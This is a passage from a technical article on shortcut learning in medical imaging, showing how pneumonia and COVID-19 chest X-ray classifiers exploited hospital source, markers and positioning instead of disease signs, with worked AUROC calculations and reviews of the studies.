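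The classifier ranks a random diseased–healthy pair correctly with probability *a*(1 − *b*) and ties with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). With ties counted as half,

AUROC = *a*(1 − *b*) + ½[*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)]

The products *ab* cancel, which leaves

AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* − *b*)/2

The result runs from 0.5 at equal prevalence to 1 when source and label overlap completely, as in some COVID-19 datasets.

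NIH and Mount Sinai together supplied 15,868 pneumonia images, of which 14,515 came from Mount Sinai, so *a* = 0.915. They supplied 138,648 images without pneumonia, of which 27,881 came from Mount Sinai, so *b* = 0.201. The formula gives

AUROC = 0.5 + (0.915 − 0.201)/2 = 0.857

Zech and colleagues added a model of this kind after outside reviewers had seen their analysis, and measured an AUROC of 0.861 (0.855–0.866) on the combined test set. The small difference from the formula's value probably comes from how patients were split between the training and test sets. The paper's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that about 36% of the Mount Sinai test images were labeled as pneumonia, a slightly higher share than in the hospital's full collection. With that prevalence, the formula gives 0.86.

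Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone therefore scored higher than any of the networks did within a single hospital. It would still be a poor screening tool, because flagging every Mount Sinai image catches 91% of the pneumonia cases and the only way to catch more is to flag everyone. In *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, Muschelli (2019) proves that the AUROC of any two-valued predictor is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which is equivalent to the same formula, and warns that the number can mislead. Most software counts a tie as half a success. If ties counted as failures, the score would be sensitivity times specificity, only 0.73 here.

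### Pairs within and between hospitals

Counting pairs also helps to explain the jointly trained network's score of 0.931. The paper's figures imply roughly this mix of diseased–healthy pairs in the combined test set:

| Diseased image from | Healthy image from | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 74% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% |
| NIH | NIH | 6% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% |

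Suppose a classifier scored every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ranked patients within each hospital exactly as well as the jointly trained network did. It would correctly rank all the pairs in the first group, 80.5% in the second, 73.3% in the third and none in the fourth. Its AUROC would be 0.74 + 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.06 × 0.733 = 0.93, close to the real network's 0.931. The real network may not have separated the hospitals so completely, but to reach that score it must have correctly ranked about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals.

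Some of that success does not come from a learned link between hospital and disease. The network trained only on NIH images could not have learned that Mount Sinai patients were more likely to have pneumonia, yet by the same calculation it ranked about 79% of the mixed pairs correctly. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images ranked about 89% correctly. Pneumonia may have been more advanced and easier to see at Mount Sinai, or the networks may have given Mount Sinai images higher scores for some other reason, such as signs of severe illness. Training on both hospitals raised the figure to 98% without improving the ranking within either one. We would expect this if the network had learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia, but observational data cannot rule out every other explanation.

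### Recognising the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to classify X-rays by hospital system. It correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). Indiana had by far the fewest training images, which may explain the lower figure.

To find out which parts of the image the network used, the team examined its last convolutional layer, which divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid of cells. They applied the network's final step to each cell separately to calculate the probability that the image came from NIH. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells gave a probability of at least 95%. The number per image ranged from 21 to 49.

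The corners contributed especially strongly. Radiology technicians place a small metal letter on or beside the patient to mark left or right, and hospitals use different letters and positions. Individual heatmaps showed that the network responded strongly to these markers. The markers cannot easily explain the result on their own, since most of the image also predicted the correct hospital, and Zech and colleagues suggest that differences in acquisition, image processing and compression supplied further cues. The grid is only rough evidence for this, because each cell draws on pixels well outside its own patch, so a marker in one corner can affect the cells around it.

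More generally, a heatmap that highlights the lungs does not guarantee that a classifier will work elsewhere. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) compared several ways of training networks on chest X-rays from two sites. One method improved performance on new data without making the heatmaps match the relevant part of the image any better.

### Changing the pneumonia rates

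To test whether networks used an X-ray's hospital of origin to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the rate was the same for men and women. Only the split of cases between the two hospitals varied. In the balanced cohort, the rate was 5% at each hospital. In the most extreme cohorts, it was 9.9% at one hospital and 0.1% at the other.

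The team trained a network on each cohort and tested it on held-out patients from the same cohort and on the Indiana images. The table also shows the AUROC, calculated from the formula, of a classifier that knows only each patient's hospital. In the first row, for example, Mount Sinai supplies 990 of the 1,000 diseased patients and 9,010 of the 19,000 healthy ones, so this AUROC is 0.5 + (0.990 − 0.474)/2 = 0.758.

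| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | Hospital alone | Internal AUROC | Indiana AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 (0.885–0.914) | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 (0.839–0.882) | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 (0.707–0.772) | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 (0.778–0.836) | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 (0.826–0.871) | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

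With equal pneumonia rates, the internal score and the external score, from Indiana, were almost identical. As the difference in rates grew, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. All four networks trained with unequal rates scored significantly lower at Indiana than on their internal tests.

This is much stronger evidence that the networks used differences between hospitals as cues than the comparison of hospitals is, because the team changed the correlation between hospital and disease themselves. Each hospital kept the same machines, software and labelling rules in all five cohorts, so these can explain the differences between rows only if the networks used them as cues.

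The two cohorts with more pneumonia at NIH are the most convincing evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The score rose from 0.739 to 0.849 when most of the cases came from NIH. If the network had ignored the hospital and Mount Sinai patients simply looked sicker, the score would have fallen, because healthy Mount Sinai patients would have looked sicker than many of the NIH patients with pneumonia. Sicker patients at Mount Sinai could, however, help explain why the internal score was even higher, at 0.899, when most of the cases came from Mount Sinai.

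The internal test sets had the same imbalance as the training data, so the internal scores reflect both what each network learned and how much knowing the hospital could improve predictions on that test. Scores within each hospital would have separated these effects, but Zech and colleagues did not report them for these cohorts.

The drop at Indiana is less certain than the internal rise. The significance tests compared each network's internal score with its Indiana score, not the networks with each other at Indiana. Indiana had 39 pneumonia cases, and every unbalanced network's confidence interval there overlaps the balanced network's. The networks' Indiana scores fall in the order shortcut learning would predict, but another measure in the preprint by Zech and colleagues does not follow that order. At the threshold that caught 38 of the 39 cases, the balanced network left 4.8% of the healthy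 Indiana images unflagged, compared with 10.2% for the network trained on the most extreme Mount Sinai cohort and 16.7% for the one trained on the milder NIH cohort. These percentages are very noisy because the threshold depends on the score of a single image, the second-lowest of the 39.

The drop might also have a cause other than a shortcut. In the extreme cohorts, one hospital supplied 99% of the pneumonia cases, so the training images showed almost no variety in how the disease looked. However, the earlier network trained on NIH images alone had about 950 pneumonia images, all from one hospital, and still scored 0.725 at Indiana. The extreme NIH cohort had about 700 training cases and scored 0.683. Lack of variety alone therefore did not ruin performance at Indiana, though the NIH-only network also had more than five times as many training images in total.

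Later experiments support the main finding. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* reports a similar test, in which networks generalised worse when site and disease were 90% correlated in the training data than when they were uncorrelated. Compton and colleagues tried to undo the effect in the 47 combinations where adding a second hospital had hurt performance. They removed images, mostly healthy ones, from the hospital with the lower prevalence until both hospitals had the same prevalence. This improved accuracy for the worst-served group in 45 of the 47 combinations, and in 33 of those the network also did better than one trained on a single hospital.

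Balancing discards images, which can reduce accuracy. It did so in 26 of the 61 combinations where adding a second hospital had helped. Compton and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the training set kept the same size as the original hospital's data. The share of all combinations in which training on a balanced pair of hospitals did worse than training on one hospital fell from 27% to 16%. Much of the harm therefore came from the loss of data.

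### Departments and scanners inside one hospital

The network that identified whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department was right on all 6,254 test images. The emergency department's images had black and white reversed and carried distinctive text. Zech and colleagues noticed these differences only when they looked through the images themselves after the network had succeeded.

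The blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* describes a heatmap for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The network responded to the heart, but also to the word "PORTABLE" and to the side marker at the edge of the image. The word helps predict heart disease because portable X-rays are used for sicker patients. It could also help at other hospitals, but a doctor would learn nothing new about the patient from it.

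Several of the same researchers tested how much such cues can matter in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019), which used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. They predicted the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00, whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with 0.79, and fracture with 0.78. They then built test sets by pairing each of 207 fracture images with an image of an unbroken hip from a similar patient. The AUROC for fracture fell as they matched more variables.

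| Variables matched between fracture and non-fracture images | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these plus scanner, department, order priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the classifier was no better than chance (0.46–0.58), and Badgeley and colleagues conclude that it had detected fractures mainly through the matched variables. But their method made this outcome more likely. They took a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its output to the ten numbers that captured the most variation between images, and fitted a simple classifier to those, without retraining the whole network on hip images. Scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers, so the classifier received plenty of information about the scanner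 and perhaps very little about fractures. They tested an Australian network in the same way, and it kept an AUROC of 0.99 after matching. That network had been built around enlarged, high-resolution views of the hip joint and trained on more fractures, but its patients could be matched on fewer variables.

Matching can also lower a score by making the test harder. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, estimated each Boston patient's risk from discharge summaries written before the X-ray. When they paired diseased and healthy patients with the same estimated risk, the AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax and from 0.92 to 0.85 for pleural effusion. The networks may have relied on visible traces of the patients' medical history. But healthy patients with a high estimated risk may also have abnormal-looking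 chests that are hard to tell from diseased ones. When the researchers kept all the images and reweighted them to remove the link between risk and disease, the drop was significant for only six of 13 findings. Matching may also have made the hip fracture test harder, although difficulty alone is a less likely explanation for a fall to chance.

### Labels, patients and markers

The three hospital systems in the pneumonia study differed in their patients and labelling as well as their images. Most Mount Sinai images were of inpatients and taken with portable machines, all the Indiana images were of outpatients, and the mix of inpatients and outpatients at NIH is unknown. Mount Sinai also had a looser labelling rule, which counted possible pneumonia as positive.

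Errors by the Mount Sinai labelling software probably did not cause the high prevalence. In a test on 122 hand-labelled reports, the software found 34 of 41 pneumonia cases and correctly marked 74 of the other 81 reports as negative. By the hand labels, 34% of these reports were pneumonia cases, the same rate as in the full collection. The likely reasons are therefore the patients and the looser rule, but the study does not show how much each contributed.

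These differences complicate the comparison between hospitals. A network may do worse at Indiana because outpatients have milder pneumonia, or because the curators there applied a stricter standard. Comparing cohorts in the experiment with altered pneumonia rates largely avoids this problem, but it doesn't show which features the networks used to tell the hospitals apart. They could have used the metal markers, the text, the contrast and compression of the images, or differences between the patients, who were on average 16 years older at Mount Sinai than at NIH. Zech and colleagues never altered the images, so their results show that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, but not how much of the effect came from image processing.

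## COVID-19 detectors trained on images from separate sources

In early 2020, some hospitals were short of laboratory tests for COVID-19, and many used chest X-rays to sort suspected cases more quickly. Researchers began training networks to detect the disease in these images. According to *Creating strong predictive models in oncology*, there were more than 1,000 papers on the subject. Few hospitals had released images of COVID-19 patients, so many researchers took their positive images from one public collection and their negative images from another, which meant that an image's source revealed its label.

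### How the 2020 training sets came together

Most of the positive images came from the COVID-19 Image Data Collection, which Cohen and two co-workers published on GitHub. They gathered X-rays from figures in scientific papers, medical websites and doctors who uploaded them. The negative images usually came from collections that predated the pandemic, such as ChestX-ray14, CheXpert or a set of 5,863 children's X-rays from Guangzhou, China.

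The first training sets contained few COVID-19 images. *Review of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Imaging Data Acquisition, Segmentation and Diagnosis* (2020) lists one with 50 COVID-19 images and 50 normal ones, on which a network reached 98% accuracy, and another with 70 COVID-19 images and 1,008 of other pneumonias, on which a network reached an AUROC of 0.952. The normal images in the first set came from the Guangzhou collection of children's X-rays, so a network could have scored well by distinguishing children from adults.

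In *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images*, Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023) reviewed 46 papers that reported accuracies above 90%. According to their tables, 26 of the papers used the GitHub collection, 20 used the children's X-rays and 17 used both. Later datasets often merged earlier ones. COVIDx, for example, combined the GitHub collection with three other COVID-19 sets and a selection of NIH images, and the larger COVID-QU also included the GitHub collection. A researcher who trained a model on one of these datasets and tested it on another could easily have used some of the same images for both.

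The positive and negative images had also been processed differently. Journals and websites had cropped, resized and compressed many of the GitHub images, and some had arrows or letters marking the disease. Arias-Garzón and colleagues show one with a blue tint and another with a yellow tint. *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery* (Haynes, Johnston and Elyan, 2024) examined 184 COVID-19 images from GitHub and 5,000 negative images from CheXpert. The CheXpert images measured at most 500 by 500 pixels, while the COVID-19 images measured between 500 and 3,500. Shrinking both to the same size can leave a difference in sharpness that matches the diagnosis. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later confirmed that contrast and sharpness differ between the two classes of COVIDx.

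Arias-Garzón and colleagues took up the subject after their earlier networks, which had done well in training and testing, gave unsatisfactory results at a hospital in Caldas, Colombia. They traced a bias to the X-ray device. For their review, they trained a network on the GitHub collection. It reached an accuracy of 96.19% but failed every measure in Aequitas, a tool that compares a classifier's errors between groups, such as men and women or patients from different places. Uneven errors are a warning sign but don't establish that a network uses a shortcut, because they can also arise when some groups have few images.

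### Identifying the source with the lungs covered

For Mount Sinai and NIH, researchers could compare the combined score with the scores within each hospital to see how much of the combined score came from the difference in prevalence. That comparison is impossible when all the COVID-19 images come from one source and all the negative images come from another, because neither source contains both classes.

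Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, therefore measured how well a network could identify an image's source with most of the lungs hidden. They used the GitHub collection, which then had 144 frontal images, and images from NIH, CheXpert and the Guangzhou set. They scaled each image to 360 pixels on its shorter side and covered the centre with a black square up to 300 pixels wide, enough to hide 69% of a square image. They then trained AlexNet, an older and simpler network design, to identify the source. As far as the records allowed, they kept each doctor's images together so that the network could not succeed by recognising an individual hospital.

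In a third version, they used a smaller black square but cropped the top and bottom of each image, because an image's proportions might reveal its source. They also equalised the contrast region by region, because the CheXpert images had visibly stronger contrast than the rest. The table gives the AUROC for telling each pair of sources apart.

| Pair of sources | 300-pixel square | 270-pixel square | 240-pixel square, cropped and equalised |
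|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub and NIH | 0.928 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| GitHub and CheXpert | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.957 |
| GitHub and Guangzhou | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.974 |
| NIH and CheXpert | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| NIH and Guangzhou | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CheXpert and Guangzhou | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.991 |

A COVID-19 detector trained on GitHub and NIH images could reach an AUROC of about 0.92 from the edges of the picture. Equalising and cropping the images barely lowered the scores, so they did not depend on overall contrast or image shape. The network could still have used text, markers, shoulders, body size or sharpness.

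The network had the most trouble identifying the source of the GitHub images. With the largest square, it assigned only 88 of the 144 to the right source, and in the third version only 59. The AUROC stayed high because the network rarely mistook an image from elsewhere for a GitHub one. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the GitHub images, which came from all over the world, don't share a common look, whereas images from each of the other sources do.

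In a second experiment, again with the lungs covered, they trained networks to separate GitHub images from two of the other sources and used the third as an external test. A fair test would give an AUROC of 0.5, since the lungs were hidden. The scores were 0.68 with NIH left out, 0.62 with CheXpert left out and 0.36 to 0.42 with Guangzhou left out, and the networks labelled nearly every image as COVID-19. The networks had apparently learned to recognise the two negative sources and label anything else as positive. A detector with this rule would label almost every patient at a new hospital as having COVID-19.

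Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, removed everything except the lungs from chest X-rays. Their networks identified an image's source with an F1 score of 0.93 on full images and 0.78 on the lungs alone. The best F1 score for detecting COVID-19 fell from 0.94 on full images to 0.83 on the lungs alone. The lungs therefore also help to identify the source, but the study cannot show whether the networks relied on image processing or signs of disease, because most of its COVID-19 images came from GitHub and most of its normal ones from a selection of NIH images.

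Both studies show that a network can identify which source an image came from, but they don't establish whether a network trained to detect COVID-19 uses that information.

### Two datasets, each tested on the other

DeGrave and colleagues trained COVID-19 detectors in the usual way and then examined them. They built Dataset I to resemble the training sets of 2020. For Dataset II, they chose two collections that one research team had published from the same region of Spain, hoping to reduce the differences between positive and negative images.

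| | Images | Patients | Labelled COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I: GitHub collection | 408 | 262 | 312 |
| Dataset I: ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 30,805 | 0 |
| Dataset II: BIMCV-COVID-19+ | 1,596 | 1,015 | 1,596 |
| Dataset II: PadChest | 96,270 | 63,939 | 0 |

Confounding was complete in Dataset II and almost complete in Dataset I, where 96 of the GitHub images showed patients without COVID-19. For Dataset I, the formula for a classifier that uses only the source has *a* = 1 and *b* = 96/112,216, which gives an AUROC of 0.9996. A detector could therefore score almost perfectly without using any information from the lungs.

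PadChest and BIMCV-COVID-19+ are both Spanish collections, but PadChest came from a single hospital before the pandemic and BIMCV-COVID-19+ from several hospitals during it. The BIMCV images also needed windowing to display properly, so DeGrave and colleagues discarded those without window settings. They also excluded all images of patients lying down, which removed one obvious sign of severe illness.

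DeGrave and colleagues trained five DenseNet-121 networks on each dataset, with different random splits, and tested them on held-out patients from the same dataset and on the other dataset. The table shows the mean AUROC and standard deviation.

| Training data | Internal AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 ± 0.006 | 0.76 ± 0.04 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 ± 0.003 | 0.70 ± 0.05 |

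The paper describes the first drop as a loss of half the performance, meaning that the margin above chance fell from 0.49 to 0.26. The drop was larger for Dataset II, so choosing collections from one region did not solve the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the gap. A large network might be more prone to learn accidental patterns than a small one, so they trained an AlexNet and a still simpler model, a logistic regression on 1,024 image features from a network trained only on everyday photographs. They also trained a DenseNet to predict COVID-19 alone instead of 15 findings at once. These alternatives had external AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.74, so none closed the gap.

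Labelling differences were another possible cause of the gap between internal and external AUROC. Many GitHub images came from journals, which tend to print clear cases. The BIMCV labels came from laboratory tests, so some of the positive patients had lungs that looked normal. DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the BIMCV images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. For networks trained on Dataset II, the external AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.74 and the internal AUROC fell to 0.973. They conclude that the difference in labelling does not explain the gap.

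That conclusion is sound for networks trained on Dataset II, but the relabelling results do not cover networks trained on Dataset I. For those networks, the external test included the patients with normal-looking lungs, which limited the achievable score. Haynes and colleagues cite a report in which radiologists detected 64% of COVID-19 cases from chest X-rays alone. If the other 36% looked just like uninfected patients, a network that recognised every visible case would rank those 36% no better than chance, and its AUROC would be 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82. On that assumption, the external score of 0.76 is not far below the maximum the images allow, and the internal score of 0.992 is more suspicious than the external one.

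### Which cues the networks used

The external scores alone could not show what the networks had learned, so DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cues in three ways. They began with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares an image *x* with reference images *r* from the negative training set. It moves from *r* to *x* in small steps and records how sensitive the network's output *f* is to each pixel along the way. The contribution of pixel *i* is the average of

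(*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

over many references and steps, with the derivative taken at each intermediate image. As a check, they replaced the 10% of pixels with the largest contributions, which changed the output more than replacing random pixels did.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 appear. Many also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

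Next, they trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) to make negative images look positive and vice versa. One network alters an image, while another is trained to distinguish altered images from real ones of the target class. Both improve until the alterations are hard to detect. Training also penalizes any failure to recover the original image when it is converted to the other class and back, which discourages unnecessary changes. The GANs made the lungs paler to add COVID-19 and darker to remove it, as a radiologist would expect. But they also added or removed markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the image borders.

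The COVID-19 detectors usually assigned the altered images to the new class. DeGrave and colleagues infer that the GANs had changed most of the features the detectors used. But the GANs changed the lungs and the markers together, so this result cannot show how much each contributed.

The manual edits give clearer evidence that the network uses the left–right markers. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient and one of an uninfected patient. The network's output is in log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). For the uninfected patient, it rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which moves the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to 50%. For the COVID-19 patient, it fell from 10.00 to 4.37, or from 99.995% to 98.8%. They repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the negative image's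 score by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score by more. The random patches also came from the other image, so the presence of pixels from another image cannot by itself explain the effect.

The shoulders tended to touch the upper border in the positive images and to be slightly lower in the negative ones. Moving the shoulders to the top corners in an uninfected patient's image raised the network's raw output from −11.24 to −4.77, a change in predicted probability of COVID-19 from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 119. The network still classified the patient as uninfected. These edits show that the cues affected the output for particular images, but they don't measure how much of the AUROC on the whole test set depends on those cues.

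| Cue | Evidence | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Left–right markers | Saliency maps, GANs, exchange of markers | Hospital's choice of marker |
| Arrows and annotations | Saliency maps, GANs | Text and symbols added for publication |
| Height of the shoulders | Saliency maps, moving the shoulders | Positioning, possibly cropping |
| Diaphragm and heart outline | Saliency maps | Positioning or view |
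| Brightness of the borders | GANs, average images of each source | Positioning, view or processing |

Only the last cue may come from image processing, and DeGrave and colleagues did not isolate it. Their methods were better suited to finding local cues. A difference in contrast or sharpness affects every pixel, so it does not stand out as a region on a saliency map, and swapping a small patch leaves most of it in place. The study is therefore strong evidence that COVID-19 detectors used source cues, but weak evidence that they used processing differences in particular.

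*Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* (Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues, 2021) came closer to isolating grey levels by comparing image histograms, which record how many pixels have each grey level but not where those pixels are. The study used 1,000 pneumonia images and 1,000 control images from each of three collections: PadChest, CheXpert and a set of relabelled NIH images. Outside the lungs, the pneumonia and control images from PadChest and NIH formed partly separate clusters. The differences were smaller inside the lungs, where the disease is. CheXpert images showed no evident clusters outside the lungs.

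Each of these comparisons used images from a single collection, so merging datasets did not cause the pattern. Differences in view cannot explain it in PadChest either, because all the images used from that dataset were taken from the back. Using different machines or exposure settings for sicker patients would produce such clusters, but so would differences in posture or build.

### Both classes from the same machines

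*A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues, 2024) avoided confounding by source by design. It used 924 images from three models of X-ray machine at two hospitals in northern Spain. In every training and test set, half of the images came from COVID-19 patients and half from healthy controls, so neither the hospital nor the machine could help predict the disease. Three radiologists had to agree that each COVID-19 image showed the disease and that each control image showed nothing abnormal.

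They trained a network on 300 images from a Fujifilm machine at the first hospital and tested it on four sets of 94 images.

| Test images | Loss of AUROC compared with the internal test |
|---|---|
| Second hospital, same Fujifilm model | 0.098 |
| Second hospital, Carestream machine | 0.189 |
| Second hospital, General Electric machine | 0.335 |

On the General Electric images, the network did no better than chance. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues attribute this to the General Electric detector, which responds in direct proportion to the radiation dose, whereas the Fujifilm and Carestream detectors respond to its logarithm. This difference changes how tissue densities map to grey levels. The explanation is plausible, but each comparison involved one model from each manufacturer and a different group of patients. The General Electric machine also processed images differently from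 the others, so the study does not show that the detector's response caused the whole drop in performance.

The loss of 0.335 is larger than either drop in the DeGrave study, and it arose from covariate shift without any source shortcut. The external scores of the 2020 detectors may therefore have fallen partly because the new images differed from the training images, in addition to any loss from shortcuts. The difference in internal scores is more informative. A fall of 0.335 to chance implies an internal AUROC of about 0.84, even though the radiologists had selected clear cases, while the detectors with complete confounding scored above 0.99. The small training set may explain some of this gap, but an inflated internal test would also produce a gap in this direction.

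The same study also found evidence that each machine model's image processing leaves a recognisable trace. The researchers used a clustering program to group the test images by their features from the network's last convolutional layer. The images fell into three groups, one for each machine model. Fujifilm images did not separate by hospital, and COVID-19 images did not separate from control images. Cropping the images to their centres, which excluded the metal markers, did not change the result.

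Adding images from the General Electric machine to the training data lowered the AUROC on Fujifilm images from the first hospital by 0.080. The heatmaps also began to highlight areas outside the lungs, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the network was learning from confounders. But they kept the total at 300 images, so the mixed training set had only 101 images from the first hospital's Fujifilm machine instead of 300. With fewer relevant examples, the network might have done worse even without confounders.

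### Whether a network can learn to ignore the source

Researchers had already developed methods that train a network to ignore the source. A typical method adds a second network, which is trained to predict the source from the first network's internal features, and penalises the first network whenever the second succeeds. DeGrave and colleagues argue that such methods cannot work when source and label coincide.

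The argument is short. Let *Z* be the features that the network extracts from an image. If *Z* carries no information about the source, it has the same distribution in both sources:

P(*Z* | source A) = P(*Z* | source B)

With complete confounding, source A contains exactly the diseased patients and source B exactly the healthy ones, so

P(*Z* | diseased) = P(*Z* | healthy)

Any score computed from *Z* then has an AUROC of 0.5, because the method has removed the information about disease along with the information about source. In an article by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, Janizek, one of the study's lead researchers, also says that these methods help when the association between source and disease is weaker but fail when it is perfect.

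The proof holds for complete confounding, but Dataset I had 96 exceptions, which were images without COVID-19 from the GitHub collection. A network could in principle learn to tell them from the collection's 312 COVID-19 images with the source held constant. But this is a very small training set, and 81 of the 96 images showed other pneumonias, so a network would learn little from it about healthy lungs.

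The proof also applies only to methods that remove everything that distinguishes the sources. A researcher can remove particular cues, such as markers, without removing the signs of disease. However, the researcher must know what the cues are, and when source and diagnosis are completely confounded, no test within the dataset can show whether any remain.

Haynes and colleagues found that a network's starting weights also matter. They trained several network designs on the 184 COVID-19 images and 5,000 CheXpert images, starting some from weights learned on everyday photographs and others from weights learned on chest X-rays. The networks that started from chest X-ray weights lost significantly less accuracy on external data. They also depended less on the rest of the image when the researchers covered the chest. Source and label coincided for both groups, so the confounding made a shortcut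 available to both but did not fully determine how much they used it.

The surest remedy for shortcut learning is to change the data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both COVID-positive and COVID-negative images. They had found that better data helped far more than changing the network design, which made little difference.

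### Shortcuts that pass an external test

DeGrave and colleagues also argue that a good score at a new hospital does not prove that a network detects the disease. If a cue predicts the label there too, it will contribute to the score.

To support this, they trained networks to identify a patient's sex and the view (AP or PA), then tested them on the dataset they were not trained on. The AUROC was at least 0.949 in every case, so a COVID-19 detector could recognise both features at a new hospital. They also report that the difference in shoulder position appears in both datasets. Since the detectors lost half their performance on external data and some of what remained may come from such cues, they conclude that only a minority of the original performance reflects real signs of COVID-19.

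Besides being recognised, a feature must correlate with the label in the same direction at both sites. Readers can check this for three features in the study's supplement.

| | Dataset I, positive source | Dataset I, negative source | Dataset II, positive source | Dataset II, negative source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 35.8% | 43.5% | 43.2% | 50.9% |
| AP view | 26.0% | 40.0% | 58.1% | 4.7% |
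| Mean age in years | 57.0 | 46.9 | 61.2 | 65.5 |

Patient sex predicts the label far too weakly to account for external scores of 0.70 and 0.76. Women were less common in the positive source of both datasets, so a detector that learned this cue from one dataset could use it on the other. But the difference is only 7.7 percentage points in each, which gives an AUROC of 0.54 for sex alone under the formula for a two-valued predictor.

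View and patient age would both have lowered the external scores, because their relationship to the COVID-19 label reverses between the two datasets. AP images were less common in the positive source than in the negative source in Dataset I, but much more common in Dataset II. A network that learned from Dataset I to treat AP images as less likely to show COVID-19, and used nothing else, would get an AUROC of 0.23 on Dataset II. Positive patients were older than negative patients in one dataset and younger in the other.

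Shoulder position is the best remaining candidate for a shortcut that raised the external AUROC, but DeGrave and colleagues did not measure how much it contributed. Their general argument is correct, but their estimate that only a minority of the performance is genuine is not well supported. The chest drains described earlier are a better example of such a shortcut. They were present in images from both Stanford and NIH, so relying on them would have raised a model's score on an external test of mostly treated patients.

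An external test can also share a source with the training data by accident. Haynes and colleagues built one of their test sets from 152 images that the GitHub collection had added after they obtained their training data. They removed duplicates, but both sets drew on some of the same websites, and the records did not always identify the hospital or the patient. They therefore called this test set a weak external test and added two others.

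### Fitness for clinical use

Reviewers judged this work harshly while the pandemic was still under way. The best-known review, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) by Roberts and colleagues, covered both chest X-rays and CT scans. It considered 62 studies, according to *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*. *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients* reports that none of them was robust and reproducible enough for routine clinical use, for reasons that included small or mismatched datasets and insufficient validation. Haynes and colleagues add that 29 of 37 papers in the review had no external validation and that 16 used children's X-rays as controls.

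Other reviewers agreed. *Machine Learning Models for Image-Based Diagnosis and Prognosis of COVID-19* called the reported performance misleading and advised against using the models in practice. *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* found that only one of 11 chest X-ray studies included external validation. The benchmarking study later tested several of the published designs on data from multiple hospitals. Its results contradicted the original papers, many of which had reported an AUROC above 0.90.

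The detectors probably did little direct harm to patients. At least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether doctors used it for diagnosis or only for research. DeGrave told the Allen School in 2021 that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", because most doctors relied on laboratory tests and hospitals were wary of liability.

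## Experiments on contrast, sharpness and window settings

Contrast and sharpness are harder to control for than a side marker, which researchers can cover or swap, because they affect the whole image and make disease visible. Correcting an image's contrast, for example, can make the pale patch of a pneumonia fainter. To test whether networks rely on contrast and sharpness, researchers have changed them while keeping the patients, markers and positioning the same.

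### Training a network to detect a change in contrast

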